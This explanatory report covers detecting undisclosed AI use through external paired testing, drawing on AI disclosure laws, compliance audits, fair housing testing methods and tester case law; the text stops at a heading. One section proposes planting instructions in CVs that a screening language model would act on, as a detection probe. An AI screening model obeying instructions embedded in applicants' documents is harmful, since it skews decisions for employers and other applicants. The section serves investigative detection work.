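# Detecting undisclosed AI deployment through external paired testing

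## Disclosure duties and how often they go unmet

External paired testing is a way to find out from the outside how an organisation treats people. The investigator sends the organisation two inquiries that match in every relevant respect except one, and compares the answers. Fair housing groups in the United States have used the method for decades to expose landlords who discriminate and deny it. It may also help detect undisclosed use of artificial intelligence. Some laws now require organisations to say when they use AI to screen job applicants, answer customers or set prices, but it is hard to catch those that don't.

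Most of these laws rely on organisations to disclose their own AI use. Each organisation decides whether the law covers its software and, if so, posts a notice or publishes a report. An official who finds no notice on a company's website cannot tell whether the company uses no AI, uses it in a way the law does not cover, or is breaking the law.

The *operator* is the organisation that uses an AI system on applicants, customers or the public (many statutes call it the "deployer"). A *covered system* is one that a given law requires to be disclosed, registered or audited. *Undisclosed deployment* means that an operator uses a covered system without making the declaration the law requires.

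### The duties as of December 2026

New York City has the longest record to examine. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* governs "automated employment decision tools", software that helps an employer choose whom to hire or promote. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that the tool will be used and which qualifications it assesses. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so these small fines can add up.

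Since January 1, 2026, Illinois employers have had to notify employees when they use AI for covered employment purposes. Failing to do so is a civil rights violation under House Bill 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act. The law defines AI broadly and includes generative AI. It leaves the timing, content and delivery of the notice to the Illinois Department of Human Rights. The department published draft rules and scheduled a hearing, but as of June 16, 2026 it had postponed the rulemaking, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Without final rules on what the notice must look like, it is harder for an outsider to say that one is missing.

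Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which takes effect on October 1, 2027, requires no bias audit, but its written notice must contain more than New York's: the tool's trade name, its purpose, the kinds of personal data it analyses, where the data come from and how to contact the operator. The operator need not disclose anything where a reasonable person would find it obvious that they were dealing with such a tool. In California, regulators were tightening their scrutiny of AI hiring tools by July 2026, amid reports of racial bias (PYMNTS, *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act and Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as passed in 2024, also included duties to tell people about AI.

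Disclosure duties may soon extend to customer service. In October 2026 New York City proposed a rule that would require businesses to disclose automated customer service systems and let customers talk to a person instead. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city when technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 for the third and later violations. The city scheduled a public hearing for November 19 and promised companies a transition period once the rule takes effect. Several states already have chatbot laws, most of which require operators to disclose that their chatbots are not human, but Sundaram found few if any that single out customer service.

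### How an employer decides that it is not covered

An employer has duties under Local Law 144 only if its tool meets the law's definition of an automated employment decision tool. The definition covers computational processes "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that issue a "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. It applies only when the employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in screening people for a job or a promotion.

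The statute left the last phrase open. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, closed it in its final rule of 2023, which gives the phrase three possible meanings:

1. "to rely solely on a simplified output", considering nothing else;
2. to use the output as one criterion among several, where it "is weighted more than any other criterion in the set";
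3. to use the output "to overrule conclusions derived from other factors including human decision-making".

Suppose an employer rates every applicant using a software score and marks from two recruiters. If the score counts for 40 percent of the total and each recruiter's mark for 30 percent, the score outweighs every other criterion, and the employer must have the software audited and give notice. If each of the three counts for a third, and the score is never used to overrule the recruiters, neither duty applies. The software, the job advertisement and the rejection letter could be identical in both cases.

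The rule also limits what counts as AI. The technique must generate a prediction or a classification, and a computer must at least partly identify the inputs and the importance of each. A filter that rejects everyone without a driving licence because a manager typed in that requirement does not qualify. A program that only transcribes an interview, or converts a CV from one format to another, does not count as producing a simplified output.

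An employer cannot avoid the law by leaving the final choice to a person, because the law covers screening at any point in the process, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). But the same guidance exempts software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, since those people have not yet applied for a specific position.

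Within these limits, each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of the law's first months, points out that two employers could license the same model but have different legal duties because they give it different influence over hiring. A job seeker assessed by that model at both employers could have a right to notice from only one of them. The law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its use of a model is out of scope.

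### Counting the notices

Wright's team tried to find out what job seekers could see. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list of 511, made up largely of firms that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. They then trained 155 students for an hour to search as job seekers would. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, and recorded anything that might be an audit report or a notice. The researchers checked these finds and discarded the many false ones, because privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits look rather similar to the documents they were after.

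Eighteen of the 391 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 with an opening in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted a report and 12 (about 4 percent) had posted a notice. Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that met the researchers' understanding of the law.

The study gives good reasons not to conclude that some 95 percent of employers were breaking the law. An employer with nothing on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool was out of scope. It might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor in what was then a new industry. It might have commissioned an audit and withheld the results to limit its legal risk, or posted the documents where a student could not find them in half an hour. It might also have sent its notices by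 email or post, as the law allows. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that the investigator sees no evidence of compliance and cannot tell whether there is a violation. They could count the employers that had complied but could not calculate a compliance rate, because outsiders did not know how many employers the law covered.

The last of those explanations applies only to notices. An employer may email a notice to each candidate but must put the audit summary on its website, so a missing summary is somewhat stronger evidence than a missing notice. The students could not have seen emailed notices because the researchers had them stop short of applying, to protect them from adverse consequences. A tester, meaning a person who poses as an applicant or customer to record how they are treated, could apply. The tester would need to live in the city, or appear to, because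 the employer owes notice only to residents.

The employers' replies show how much the definition matters. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, sent them two rounds of emails for the study, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two of the other three supplied audit reports that the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Another employer, in the main sample, had posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool.

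There is also some indirect evidence of real concealment. The published audits reported *impact ratios*, which divide the rate at which a tool selects members of one group by the rate for the most selected group. A ratio under 0.8 is a conventional warning sign in US employment law, and only nine of the 386 published ratios fell below it. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer might well decide that withholding an audit is cheaper, since Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit that relied on a published audit could cost much more. They note that their data are consistent with selective publication but do not prove it.

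A later count was not much higher. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, but it is again unknown how many of the 500 were required to have one.

### The Comptroller's audit

The enforcing agency might be able to tell who is covered even if outsiders cannot. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors found enforcement "ineffective".

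The figure that commentators repeat most often comes from a check of 32 companies' bias audits. City staff found one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential ones. This is a serious criticism of the city's reviewers, but it doesn't show how often companies hide their use of AI. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that all 32 companies had already published bias audits; the city had taken their names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The sample therefore could not have included a company that used a covered tool and published nothing. The 17 potential violations concerned matters such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and how the company had posted the results.

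Complaints were supposed to reveal such companies, but very few arrived. To see why, the auditors called 311, the city's public helpline, with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. A 311 operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

Better call routing would solve only part of this. In its guidance, the department tells complainants to give the "name and type" of the tool. If the employer never disclosed the tool, an applicant can hardly know either, and may have no reason to suspect that software was involved. A complaint-based system therefore works worst when the operator has disclosed nothing.

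Accounts differ on whether the city could have looked for violations itself. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's auditors found the law allowed proactive enforcement, but the department rarely used it. The auditors searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that might use or sell such tools.

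The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including clearer filing instructions, better complaint tracking and more interviews and tool demonstrations. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for detecting violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had listed. The department had done little to look for violations, so the lack of evidence it cited is weak reassurance.

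State auditors met the same difficulty in a separate 2026 audit of New York City agencies' own use of AI, and noted that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026).

The hiring rule does not appear to have changed in 2026. The city's rule page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, lists the version that took effect in July 2023. The City Council did pass *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The department has changed more. Samuel Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner around the start of the year. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has since expanded the department's budget and staff, and that it has gained a Research and Analytics Division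 for data-heavy investigations. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale, a law firm that defends such companies, advises them to inventory their automated employment decision tools before the department calls. This advice is a forecast of enforcement and does not show that the department has imposed penalties.

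### What an outside test has to show

An investigator looking for undisclosed deployment without the operator's help may have to establish up to three things: that the process is automated, that the automation is AI, and that the AI plays the part in the decision that the law covers. Evidence that supports one of these often does little to support another.

If an applicant sends in a CV at two in the morning and receives a rejection four minutes later, almost certainly no person read it. But the rejection may have come from the driving-licence filter described above, which is automatic and is not AI under New York's rule. Even if the investigator has good evidence that a language model processed the CV, the employer may owe no notice, because the model may only have copied names and dates into a form, or produced a score that counted for no more than a recruiter's opinion.

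How much an investigator has to prove depends on the law. The table lists four of the rules above. Its Illinois and Connecticut entries follow the Washington Legal Foundation's summary.

| Rule | Must the automation be AI? | What part must it play? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes; a computer must at least partly identify the inputs and their importance | Sole basis, heaviest criterion, or power to overrule other conclusions |
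| Illinois, House Bill 3773 | Yes, including generative AI | Use for a covered employment purpose |
| Connecticut, Senate Bill 5 (from October 2027) | No; computational processing of personal data is enough | A "substantial factor" in an employment decision |
| New York City, proposed customer service rule | No; any technology in place of a person | All or substantially all of the communication |

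The proposed customer service rule would be the easiest to test from outside, because an investigator would need to show only that a machine was conducting the conversation, and a customer can observe the conversation. Local Law 144 is the hardest of the four to test because it depends on how much weight an employer gives to a score, which is part of the employer's internal procedure.

Outsiders can only run *black-box tests*, in which the investigator sees only what goes into a system and what comes out. The basic method is to send a *matched pair* of inquiries, which are alike in every relevant way except for one feature the investigator chooses. If that feature would affect software but not a human reader, a consistent difference in the answers is evidence of automation, and it may be evidence of AI if the feature is well chosen. When a system writes its own answers, the investigator can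 also look for a *behavioural fingerprint*, a pattern in the answers stable enough to identify the model that produced them.

Neither technique directly shows how much the output counted. If a small change in a CV reliably turns rejections into interviews, the software probably has considerable influence over who advances. New York's rule applies only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. To establish whether the score outweighs every other criterion, an investigator will usually need the employer's own documents.

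## How a fair housing test is run

In a fair housing test, a matched pair of people who differ in race or another legally protected trait ask the same landlord or agent about the same home. Fair housing groups have investigated complaints this way since the 1960s, according to *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014), published by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). About once a decade since the late 1970s, HUD has also paid for a national study that uses the method to measure discrimination across the housing market. The 2000 study is the easiest to follow from start to finish because the researchers published everything, including the testers' instructions.

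### One rental test from start to finish

A fair housing test can start from a newspaper advertisement, such as one for a two-bedroom flat at $1,050 a month. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, ran the 2000 study for HUD. Its staff drew advertisements at random from each week's Sunday papers, leaving out luxury, subsidised and shared housing, among others. A public advertisement gives both testers the same believable reason to get in touch. HUD argues that using public advertisements also answers part of an ethical objection to testing, since an agent who advertises has invited inquiries from anyone.

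Before either tester visits, a staff member phones the agent to check that the flat is still available and to ask its size, its rent and the date it falls vacant. The researchers choose at random which tester visits first, and the form that authorises the test lists the order. If the white tester always went first, some flats would be taken by the time the minority tester arrived, and the researchers would count those cases as discrimination.

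The local organisation running the test needs two people who could pass for the same kind of tenant. *Fair Housing Testing* (Aranda and Sewell, 2015) describes how the Urban Institute chose testers for its later studies, which included more than 13,000 paired tests. Recruiters turned away anyone who worked in the housing industry, had close family in it, or was unsure of staying objective. They matched partners on age and gender and tried to match them on temperament, pairing outgoing people together and reserved people together. After five or six hours of training, each recruit carried out a complete practice test. Some then left because they disliked claiming a job or a family they didn't have. More recent studies also capped the number of tests one person could do, to limit the effect of any one tester's manner on the results.

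Each tester then receives a financial identity that fits the flat. In the guide printed in *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* (Turner, Ross and colleagues, 2002), a rent between $1,001 and $1,100 calls for a household income of four times the top of that band, which is $4,400 a month or $52,800 a year. The coordinator picks a matching occupation from a list of typical local salaries. In the guide's sample city, a pharmacist's median salary of $52,690 would fit. Both partners have excellent credit, have always paid their rent on time, don't smoke and have no pets. The coordinator meets each of them separately to go through the assignment.

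At the agent's office, the tester asks about the advertised flat, then about similar ones, and then asks to see whatever is available. The tester notes the address, rent, deposit, fees, length of lease and date of availability, and expresses no preference for a neighbourhood beyond the one assigned. If the agent offers an application form, the tester takes it away but does not complete it. If there is a waiting list, the tester asks how long it is and politely declines to join. The second tester has to visit soon enough that the flat is probably still available, but not so soon that the agent connects the two visits.

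After the visit, each tester fills in a standard report alone. Partners do not compare experiences or write down any conclusion about discrimination. A tester who knew that the other had received a warm welcome might remember an ordinary one as cold. In about a tenth of the tests in 2000, chosen at random, the tester also had to write a full narrative of the visit. Testers learned of this requirement only after the visit, which discouraged them from inventing one. The coordinator then went over the forms with the tester in person and kept the file open for 14 days to log any calls or letters from the agent. The data files from HUD's studies also record whether each test passed a quality review, and HUD's *Raw Data Codebook* has separate codes for a breach of protocol and a fabricated test. The records matter even more in a legal complaint that rests on testing alone, because HUD investigators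 interview the testers.

The comparison needs rules because a visit can go well or badly in many ways. For rentals, the researchers in 2000 ranked 14 items by importance before they looked at the results. The first was whether the advertised flat was available, followed by whether the tester saw it and what the agent said it cost. The last was whether the agent said the tester was qualified to rent. The researchers counted as favoured whichever partner was treated better on the highest-ranked item where their treatment differed. Fixing the ranking in advance prevented analysts from searching the 14 items for one that supported the answer they expected.

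The researchers also applied a stricter rule, which counted a tester as favoured only if that tester did better on at least one item and the partner did better on none. This rule can classify a test as neutral even when one tester saw the flat and the other got only a follow-up call. The ranking avoids that mistake, but a single chance difference can determine its result, so HUD reported both. It warned that neither rule could replace case-by-case judgement about whether an agent had broken the law.

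### The 2012 national study

In the most recent of HUD's four national studies of race and ethnicity, the Urban Institute ran 8,047 paired tests across 28 metropolitan areas, 4,838 on rental homes and 3,209 on homes for sale. The study cost $9 million, according to Associated Press' *Housing Discrimination* (2013). By then staff were choosing homes from websites such as Craigslist and Zillow. One tester in each pair was white and the other was Black, Hispanic or Asian. Each tester tried to make an appointment by phone or email, then visited and asked to see homes. The researchers compared how the two testers were treated at each step.

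Agents rarely refused to help a tester at all. In the rental tests with Black and white partners, both testers got an appointment 94.6 percent of the time, and in 95 percent of the visits that followed, the agent told both about at least one available home. The gaps appeared in the number of homes agents told each tester about. The table gives the rental results from Pitingolo and Ross (2015), *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012*, as percentages of tests. The last column is the difference between the white-favoured and minority-favoured shares, calculated before rounding.

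| Outcome and minority partner | White tester favoured | Minority tester favoured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told about more homes: Black | 27.5 | 18.5 | 9.0 |
| Told about more homes: Hispanic | 29.1 | 16.2 | 12.8 |
| Told about more homes: Asian | 27.0 | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Saw more homes: Black | 16.9 | 14.1 | 2.8 |
| Saw more homes: Hispanic | 18.9 | 12.9 | 6.0 |
| Saw more homes: Asian | 20.4 | 14.9 | 5.5 |

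*Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) found that, across all steps of the test, Black renters learned of 11.4 percent fewer homes than their white partners and saw 4.2 percent fewer. The gaps were wider for Black buyers, who learned of 17.0 percent fewer and saw 17.7 percent fewer. The study found no significant gap for Hispanic buyers.

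A further check makes it more likely that ethnicity caused these differences. Coders judged each tester's race or ethnicity from an audio recording and a photograph. Renters whom the coders readily identified as Black, Hispanic or Asian had seen fewer homes than minority testers who could pass for white. There is no obvious reason why a gap caused by a flaw in the protocol would vary with the coders' judgements.

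The study probably understates total discrimination. All the testers could easily afford the homes they asked about, and less financially secure applicants may fare worse. The tests also stopped before anyone applied, so they missed any discrimination in credit checks or lease negotiations.

### Gross and net measures

The *gross measure* of unequal treatment is the share of tests in which the white tester did better. In rental tests that paired Black and white testers, the white tester was told about more homes in 27.5 percent of tests. The *net measure* subtracts the share in which the minority tester did better. The Black tester was told about more homes in 18.5 percent of tests, so the net measure was 9.0 percent.

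Researchers subtract because chance can also lead to different treatment of two testers. In one of the 2012 rental tests, a white tester asked for a two-bedroom apartment, saw it and a one-bedroom, and left with application details for both. Two hours later, an agent at the same office told a Hispanic tester that nothing was available. This looks like discrimination and may well have been, but other people could have rented both apartments in the meantime. An agent may also forget a vacancy, or the two testers may meet different agents who know about different homes. The gross measure counts every such accident that favours the white tester.

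The net measure removes accidental differences in treatment if accidents favour each side equally often and nothing except accident ever favours the minority tester. The second condition is doubtful. Some landlords prefer tenants of their own minority group, and some agents steer white customers away from homes in minority neighbourhoods. In these cases the net measure subtracts real differences in treatment along with the accidental ones, so HUD treats it as a lower bound. Turner and colleagues still gave it more weight in 2012 than earlier national studies had, because 25 years of analysis had convinced them that the gross figures included many chance differences.

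Sending a third tester lets researchers measure chance directly. If two testers of the same race, with the same assigned history, get different answers, race cannot be the reason. Researchers ran about 70 such tests in each of two areas, Baltimore and Miami. In half of them, a minority tester went first and two white testers followed. In the other half, the races were reversed.

An annex to HUD's *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* gives the early results. In 15.5 percent of the Black and white rental tests, the partners got different answers about whether the advertised flat was available, with 9.9 percent favouring the white tester and 5.6 percent the Black tester. Testers of the same race also got different answers 15.5 percent of the time, so chance could explain all of the disagreement on that item. When it came to invitations to fill in an application, Black and white partners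 differed in 39.4 percent of tests, mostly in the Black tester's favour, while testers of the same race differed in only 9.9 percent. Some agents were apparently favouring Black testers systematically in these invitations, which the net measure would have counted as noise.

HUD concluded that the net measure was generally a reasonable estimate, but warned that the samples were small. Pitingolo and Ross agreed that the three-person tests gave no sign that the net measure understated discrimination, although the application figures are at least one exception.

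### Newsday's investigation of Long Island

Newsday, a daily newspaper on Long Island, New York, used paired tests to investigate estate agents. Its reporters began in 2016 after noticing persistent segregation in census figures, and the paper published the 13-part series "Long Island Divided" in November 2019, according to Editor & Publisher's *Newsday Investigation Finds Evidence of Unequal Treatment Among House Buyers*. The local news site 27east reports that a white tester and a minority tester went to the same agent and asked for homes in the same general area at a similar price. Newsday assigned them identical finances and housing needs, according to a teaching case from the City University of New York. The testers, some of whom were actors, carried hidden cameras, as Newsday's *Behind the scenes of our investigation* describes.

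The reporters told PBS that they had run 86 tests and found evidence in 34 of them, or 40 percent, that the minority tester was treated worse. For Black testers the figure was 49 percent, according to Newsday's *LI Divided*. Two fair housing experts helped judge the tests.

Newsday's 40 percent cannot be compared directly with the 9 percent in HUD's study. Newsday's is a gross figure for home buyers on Long Island, and it depends on judgements about whole encounters, including which neighbourhoods the agent suggested. The HUD figure is a net difference on a single item for renters across the country.

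The newspaper's approach was closer to *enforcement testing*, in which an organisation gathers evidence about particular firms. Turner and colleagues explain that a national study needs many providers and a rigid script, whereas an enforcement tester can react to what the agent does, test the same firm repeatedly and write a detailed account. A recording can also reveal a motive, which a count of homes cannot. In the 2012 study, one agent told a white tester to avoid South Albuquerque because it had "too many Hispanics".

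### When matched testers are not really alike

A coordinator cannot match two testers perfectly. One may be friendlier or better dressed. Most testers also know the purpose of the study, and those who expect discrimination may behave in ways that lead to a cooler reception. In 1993, after examining tests of employers, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed that a paired test can mislead even when the two groups are identical on average, if one group varies more than the other in qualities the researcher cannot see.

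A made-up example shows how. An employer interviews everyone whose overall promise, as the employer judges it, clears a certain bar. Part of that promise is on the CV and part is not. The chance of an interview is then

Φ((x − c − d) / σ)

where x is what the CV is worth, c is the bar, d is any penalty the employer imposes on the applicant's group, σ is the spread of the unseen qualities within that group, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. Suppose the CVs of both groups fall one point short of the bar and the employer penalises nobody. The spread is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. About 15.9 percent of group A get an interview and 30.9 percent of group B, because more of group B have unseen qualities far above average. The test shows a large gap although the employer applies the same bar to everyone. With CVs one point above the bar, the gap would run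 the other way, at 84.1 percent for group A and 69.1 percent for group B.

The same mechanism can hide discrimination. If the CVs are again one point short and the employer takes a full point off everyone in group B, group B's rate falls from 30.9 to 15.9 percent. This matches group A's rate, so the investigator sees equal treatment.

A *correspondence test* avoids the problem of unlike testers by using written applications or inquiries from fictitious people, which can be identical except for the name or another chosen signal. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) describes this as one of the two main forms of housing audit, usually conducted over the internet. It is also far cheaper to repeat. *Racial Discrimination and Housing Outcomes in the United States Rental Market* (Christensen, Sarmiento-Barbieri and Timmins) reports more than 25,000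 interactions with property managers in the 50 largest US cities. A 2013 HUD study of same-sex couples used 6,833 matched pairs of emails. Landlords favoured heterosexual couples over gay couples in 15.9 percent of those tests and over lesbian couples in 15.6 percent, but the net difference was smaller and was significant only for gay couples.

Written tests remove differences in manner and appearance, but they usually capture only the first reply. They also don't solve the problem of unequal spread, because the reader of a CV still has to guess what it leaves out and may consider one group riskier than the other.

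Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* offers a correction for this, which requires the investigator to vary the applicants' qualifications as well as their group. In the example where discrimination was hidden, both groups started at 15.9 percent. Adding half a point to every CV raises group A's rate to 30.9 percent but group B's only to 22.7 percent. A wider spread makes any single qualification matter less, so group B's weaker response shows that its σ is twice as large. The investigator can then solve the formula for d, which gives the hidden penalty.

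When economists applied the correction to a large experiment on the hiring of older and younger men, some of the evidence of age discrimination disappeared. But the correction works only if employers value the extra qualification equally in both groups. An employer who discounts the achievements of group B would produce the same weak response, and researchers would mistake that for a wider spread. The correction also cannot be used on a study in which every applicant had the same qualifications.

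### Changing the question to whether AI is present

A housing investigator usually assumes that a person made the decision and asks whether that person treated two people unequally. An investigator looking for undisclosed AI needs a pair that differs in a feature that software and people respond to differently. One possible feature is a *planted instruction*, text in a submitted document that a language model is likely to act on and a human reader is not. The investigator sends an employer two equivalent CVs, only one of which contains the instruction. A recruiter who reads them should treat them alike, while a language model might rate one higher. A matched pair whose members are treated differently is called a *discordant pair*.

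A discordant pair in a housing test shows the unequal treatment under investigation, but in an AI test it is only a clue that AI was used. Its value depends on how often the same feature changes the answer when no AI is involved. The investigator therefore needs *reference samples*, which are answers to the same pairs from operators known to use AI and from operators known not to. Suppose a feature changes the answer in 60 percent of pairs sent to AI users and in 5 percent of those sent to human recruiters. An employer with a rate near 60 percent then looks like the AI users. If human recruiters also reacted in 50 percent of pairs, perhaps because they noticed the odd text and rejected the CV, the same result would be weak evidence of AI use.

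Good reference samples will be hard to find. Employers that have published a bias audit under New York's Local Law 144 are an obvious source of AI users, but there are few of them, and firms that disclose may use different software from firms that don't. Employers that don't use AI are even harder to identify, because an employer outside the law's scope may still use it. It may be safer to pay experienced recruiters to screen the test CVs by hand, under supervision. Even then, people who know they are in a study may read more carefully than a recruiter with 300 applications.

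Much of the housing protocol carries over. The investigator should still randomise which member of the pair goes first, and whoever classifies the replies should not know which CV contained the feature. A *duplicate test* replaces the third tester. The investigator sends the same inquiry more than once to see how much the answers vary on their own. Two identical CVs would attract attention, so the duplicates may need different names and wording, which brings back some of the matching problem. Duplicates matter more than they do in housing because the net measure may not work. Subtracting the results that favour one member from those that favour the other makes sense if the investigator can predict which member software will favour. If some systems reward a feature and others penalise it, the effects would cancel out across employers, and the net measure could be zero even if every employer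 used AI.

The applicants' qualifications have to change too. Housing testers are given strong qualifications so that an agent has no legitimate reason to turn them away. In an AI test, a CV that strong could hide the software's effect, since an employer might interview both members of the pair however the software scored the planted feature. In Heckman and Siegelman's formula, a small shift in an applicant's score changes the outcome only near the employer's cutoff. The investigator does not know where that cutoff is, and so should send pairs at several levels of qualification. This also supplies the variation that Neumark's correction requires.

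A national housing study can test many agents once each, because it aims to describe a market. A finding of undisclosed deployment concerns one operator, so testers must send that operator enough pairs to distinguish a pattern from chance. Repeated tests are more likely to be detected. In 2000, the Urban Institute's staff dropped an advertisement from the sample if another pair had already visited the same agent that week, and an employer with a single vacancy may notice a run of similar CVs just as quickly.

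Housing testers also do not submit applications, because, as HUD notes, testing protocols cannot legally include false information in a rental or loan application. Software that screens job applicants, however, usually runs only after someone has applied.

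## The legal history of testers, 1968 to 2026

Testers deceive the people they visit by claiming jobs and incomes they don't have and asking about homes they don't intend to rent. US courts have therefore had to decide whether to accept their evidence, and whether testers or the organisations that send them can sue. Judges accepted the evidence early on. The right to sue is less settled and has become harder to establish since 2021, especially for organisations.

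### The Fair Housing Act and the first rulings on evidence

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 made it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race, colour, religion or national origin. Congress added sex in 1974, and disability and families with children in 1988. In the law review note *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman*, McRae quotes the Act's aim as "truly integrated and balanced living patterns".

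A landlord who turned someone away could usually give an innocent reason, such as that the apartment was already rented. Often the only way to show that the reason was false was to send someone else to ask. Landlords objected that these testers were liars with a cause to promote. The Supreme Court had already dealt with a similar objection in *Evers v. Dwyer* (1958), brought by a Black man in Memphis who had boarded a city bus and refused to sit at the back. The Court held that it did not matter if he had boarded the bus only to sue.

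The federal courts of appeals, which are organized into regions called circuits, took the same view of housing testers. In *Hamilton v. Miller* (1973), the Tenth Circuit remarked that housing discrimination would be difficult to prove without them. The Seventh Circuit went further in *Richardson v. Howard* (1983). It regretted that testers had to mislead landlords but thought this a minor harm compared with the benefit of defeating racial discrimination. It added that testers also help honest landlords by refuting false accusations.

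These rulings allow a tester to give evidence, but a judge or jury need not believe it. A landlord's lawyer can still challenge a careless test.

### Havens Realty v. Coleman

In January 1979, three people and a fair housing group sued Havens Realty, which owned two apartment complexes near Richmond, Virginia. They accused the company of *racial steering*, or directing Black and white renters to different buildings or neighbourhoods. One of the three, Paul Coles, was a Black man who actually wanted an apartment. The other two, Sylvia Coleman and Kent Willis, were testers for the group, Housing Opportunities Made Equal (HOME). According to the complaint, the company told Coleman, who was Black, that it had no apartments, and told Willis, who was white, that it had vacancies.

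A plaintiff in a US federal court needs *standing*. Article III of the Constitution limits these courts to real disputes, so the plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. Coleman had never wanted an apartment, so it was not obvious that she had been injured.

In *Havens Realty Corporation v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that the alleged lie was itself an injury. Section 804(d) of the Act makes it unlawful to tell "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. The justices read this as a legal right to truthful information about housing. A tester who hears such a lie has suffered the harm that Congress meant to prevent, even if she expected the lie and did not intend to rent. The Court contrasted this with section 804(a), which forbids refusing to rent after a "bona fide offer". A tester makes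 no such offer, but Congress did not require one in section 804(d).

Willis could not sue as a tester because the company had told him the truth. Both testers could still try to show that steering had deprived them of the benefits of living in an integrated community, but they would have to prove they lived close enough to be affected.

HOME had standing for a different reason. It ran a housing counselling and referral service, and it alleged that the company's steering had hampered that service and drained its resources. The Court held that, if this was true, HOME had suffered an injury of its own. The case was at an early stage, so the justices assumed the allegation was true and left HOME to prove it at trial.

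Coleman established testers' right to sue, but her own claim as a tester was too late. At the time, the Act gave plaintiffs 180 days to file, and her visits were older than that when she sued. Congress has since extended the limit to two years.

According to the Equal Rights Center's page *Fair Housing Council of Greater Washington*, an interfaith group of community leaders founded the council in 1983 to carry out testing and outreach. In 1990 the council won *Spann v. Colonial Village*, which strengthened the right of fair housing organisations to sue in their own name.

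### Testers who apply for jobs

Employment testers have relied on two statutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by employers and employment agencies. Section 1981, which dates from 1866, gives everyone the same right to make contracts that white citizens have.

*Fair Employment Council v. BMC Marketing* (1994) arose after a Washington group sent Black and white testers with matching credentials to an employment agency and alleged that the agency had favoured the white testers. The D.C. Circuit rejected the testers' own claims. Because they had lied about themselves, no contract they obtained would have bound the agency, so they had lost nothing that section 1981 protects. Title VII did not offer them damages at the time of the tests. They could seek only an order about the agency's future conduct, but they had not shown that the agency was likely to discriminate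 against them again.

The council itself could continue its suit, but only on the ground that the agency's discrimination had made its other work harder. It could not count the cost of the tests as an injury, because it had chosen to run them. Courts have used this distinction against testing groups ever since.

The Seventh Circuit was more favourable to testers in *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000). Two Black women, working as testers for a legal aid organisation in Chicago, had applied to a security company for a receptionist's job they did not want. The court followed *Havens* and reasoned that Title VII protects people from discrimination while they compete for work, so a tester can be injured without wanting the job. By then Congress had amended Title VII to allow damages, which removed one obstacle in the Washington case. The testers' section 1981 claim still failed because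 they never intended to enter into a contract.

The same person, telling the same lies to the same employer, could therefore have a claim under one statute and none under another.

### Missing information after TransUnion

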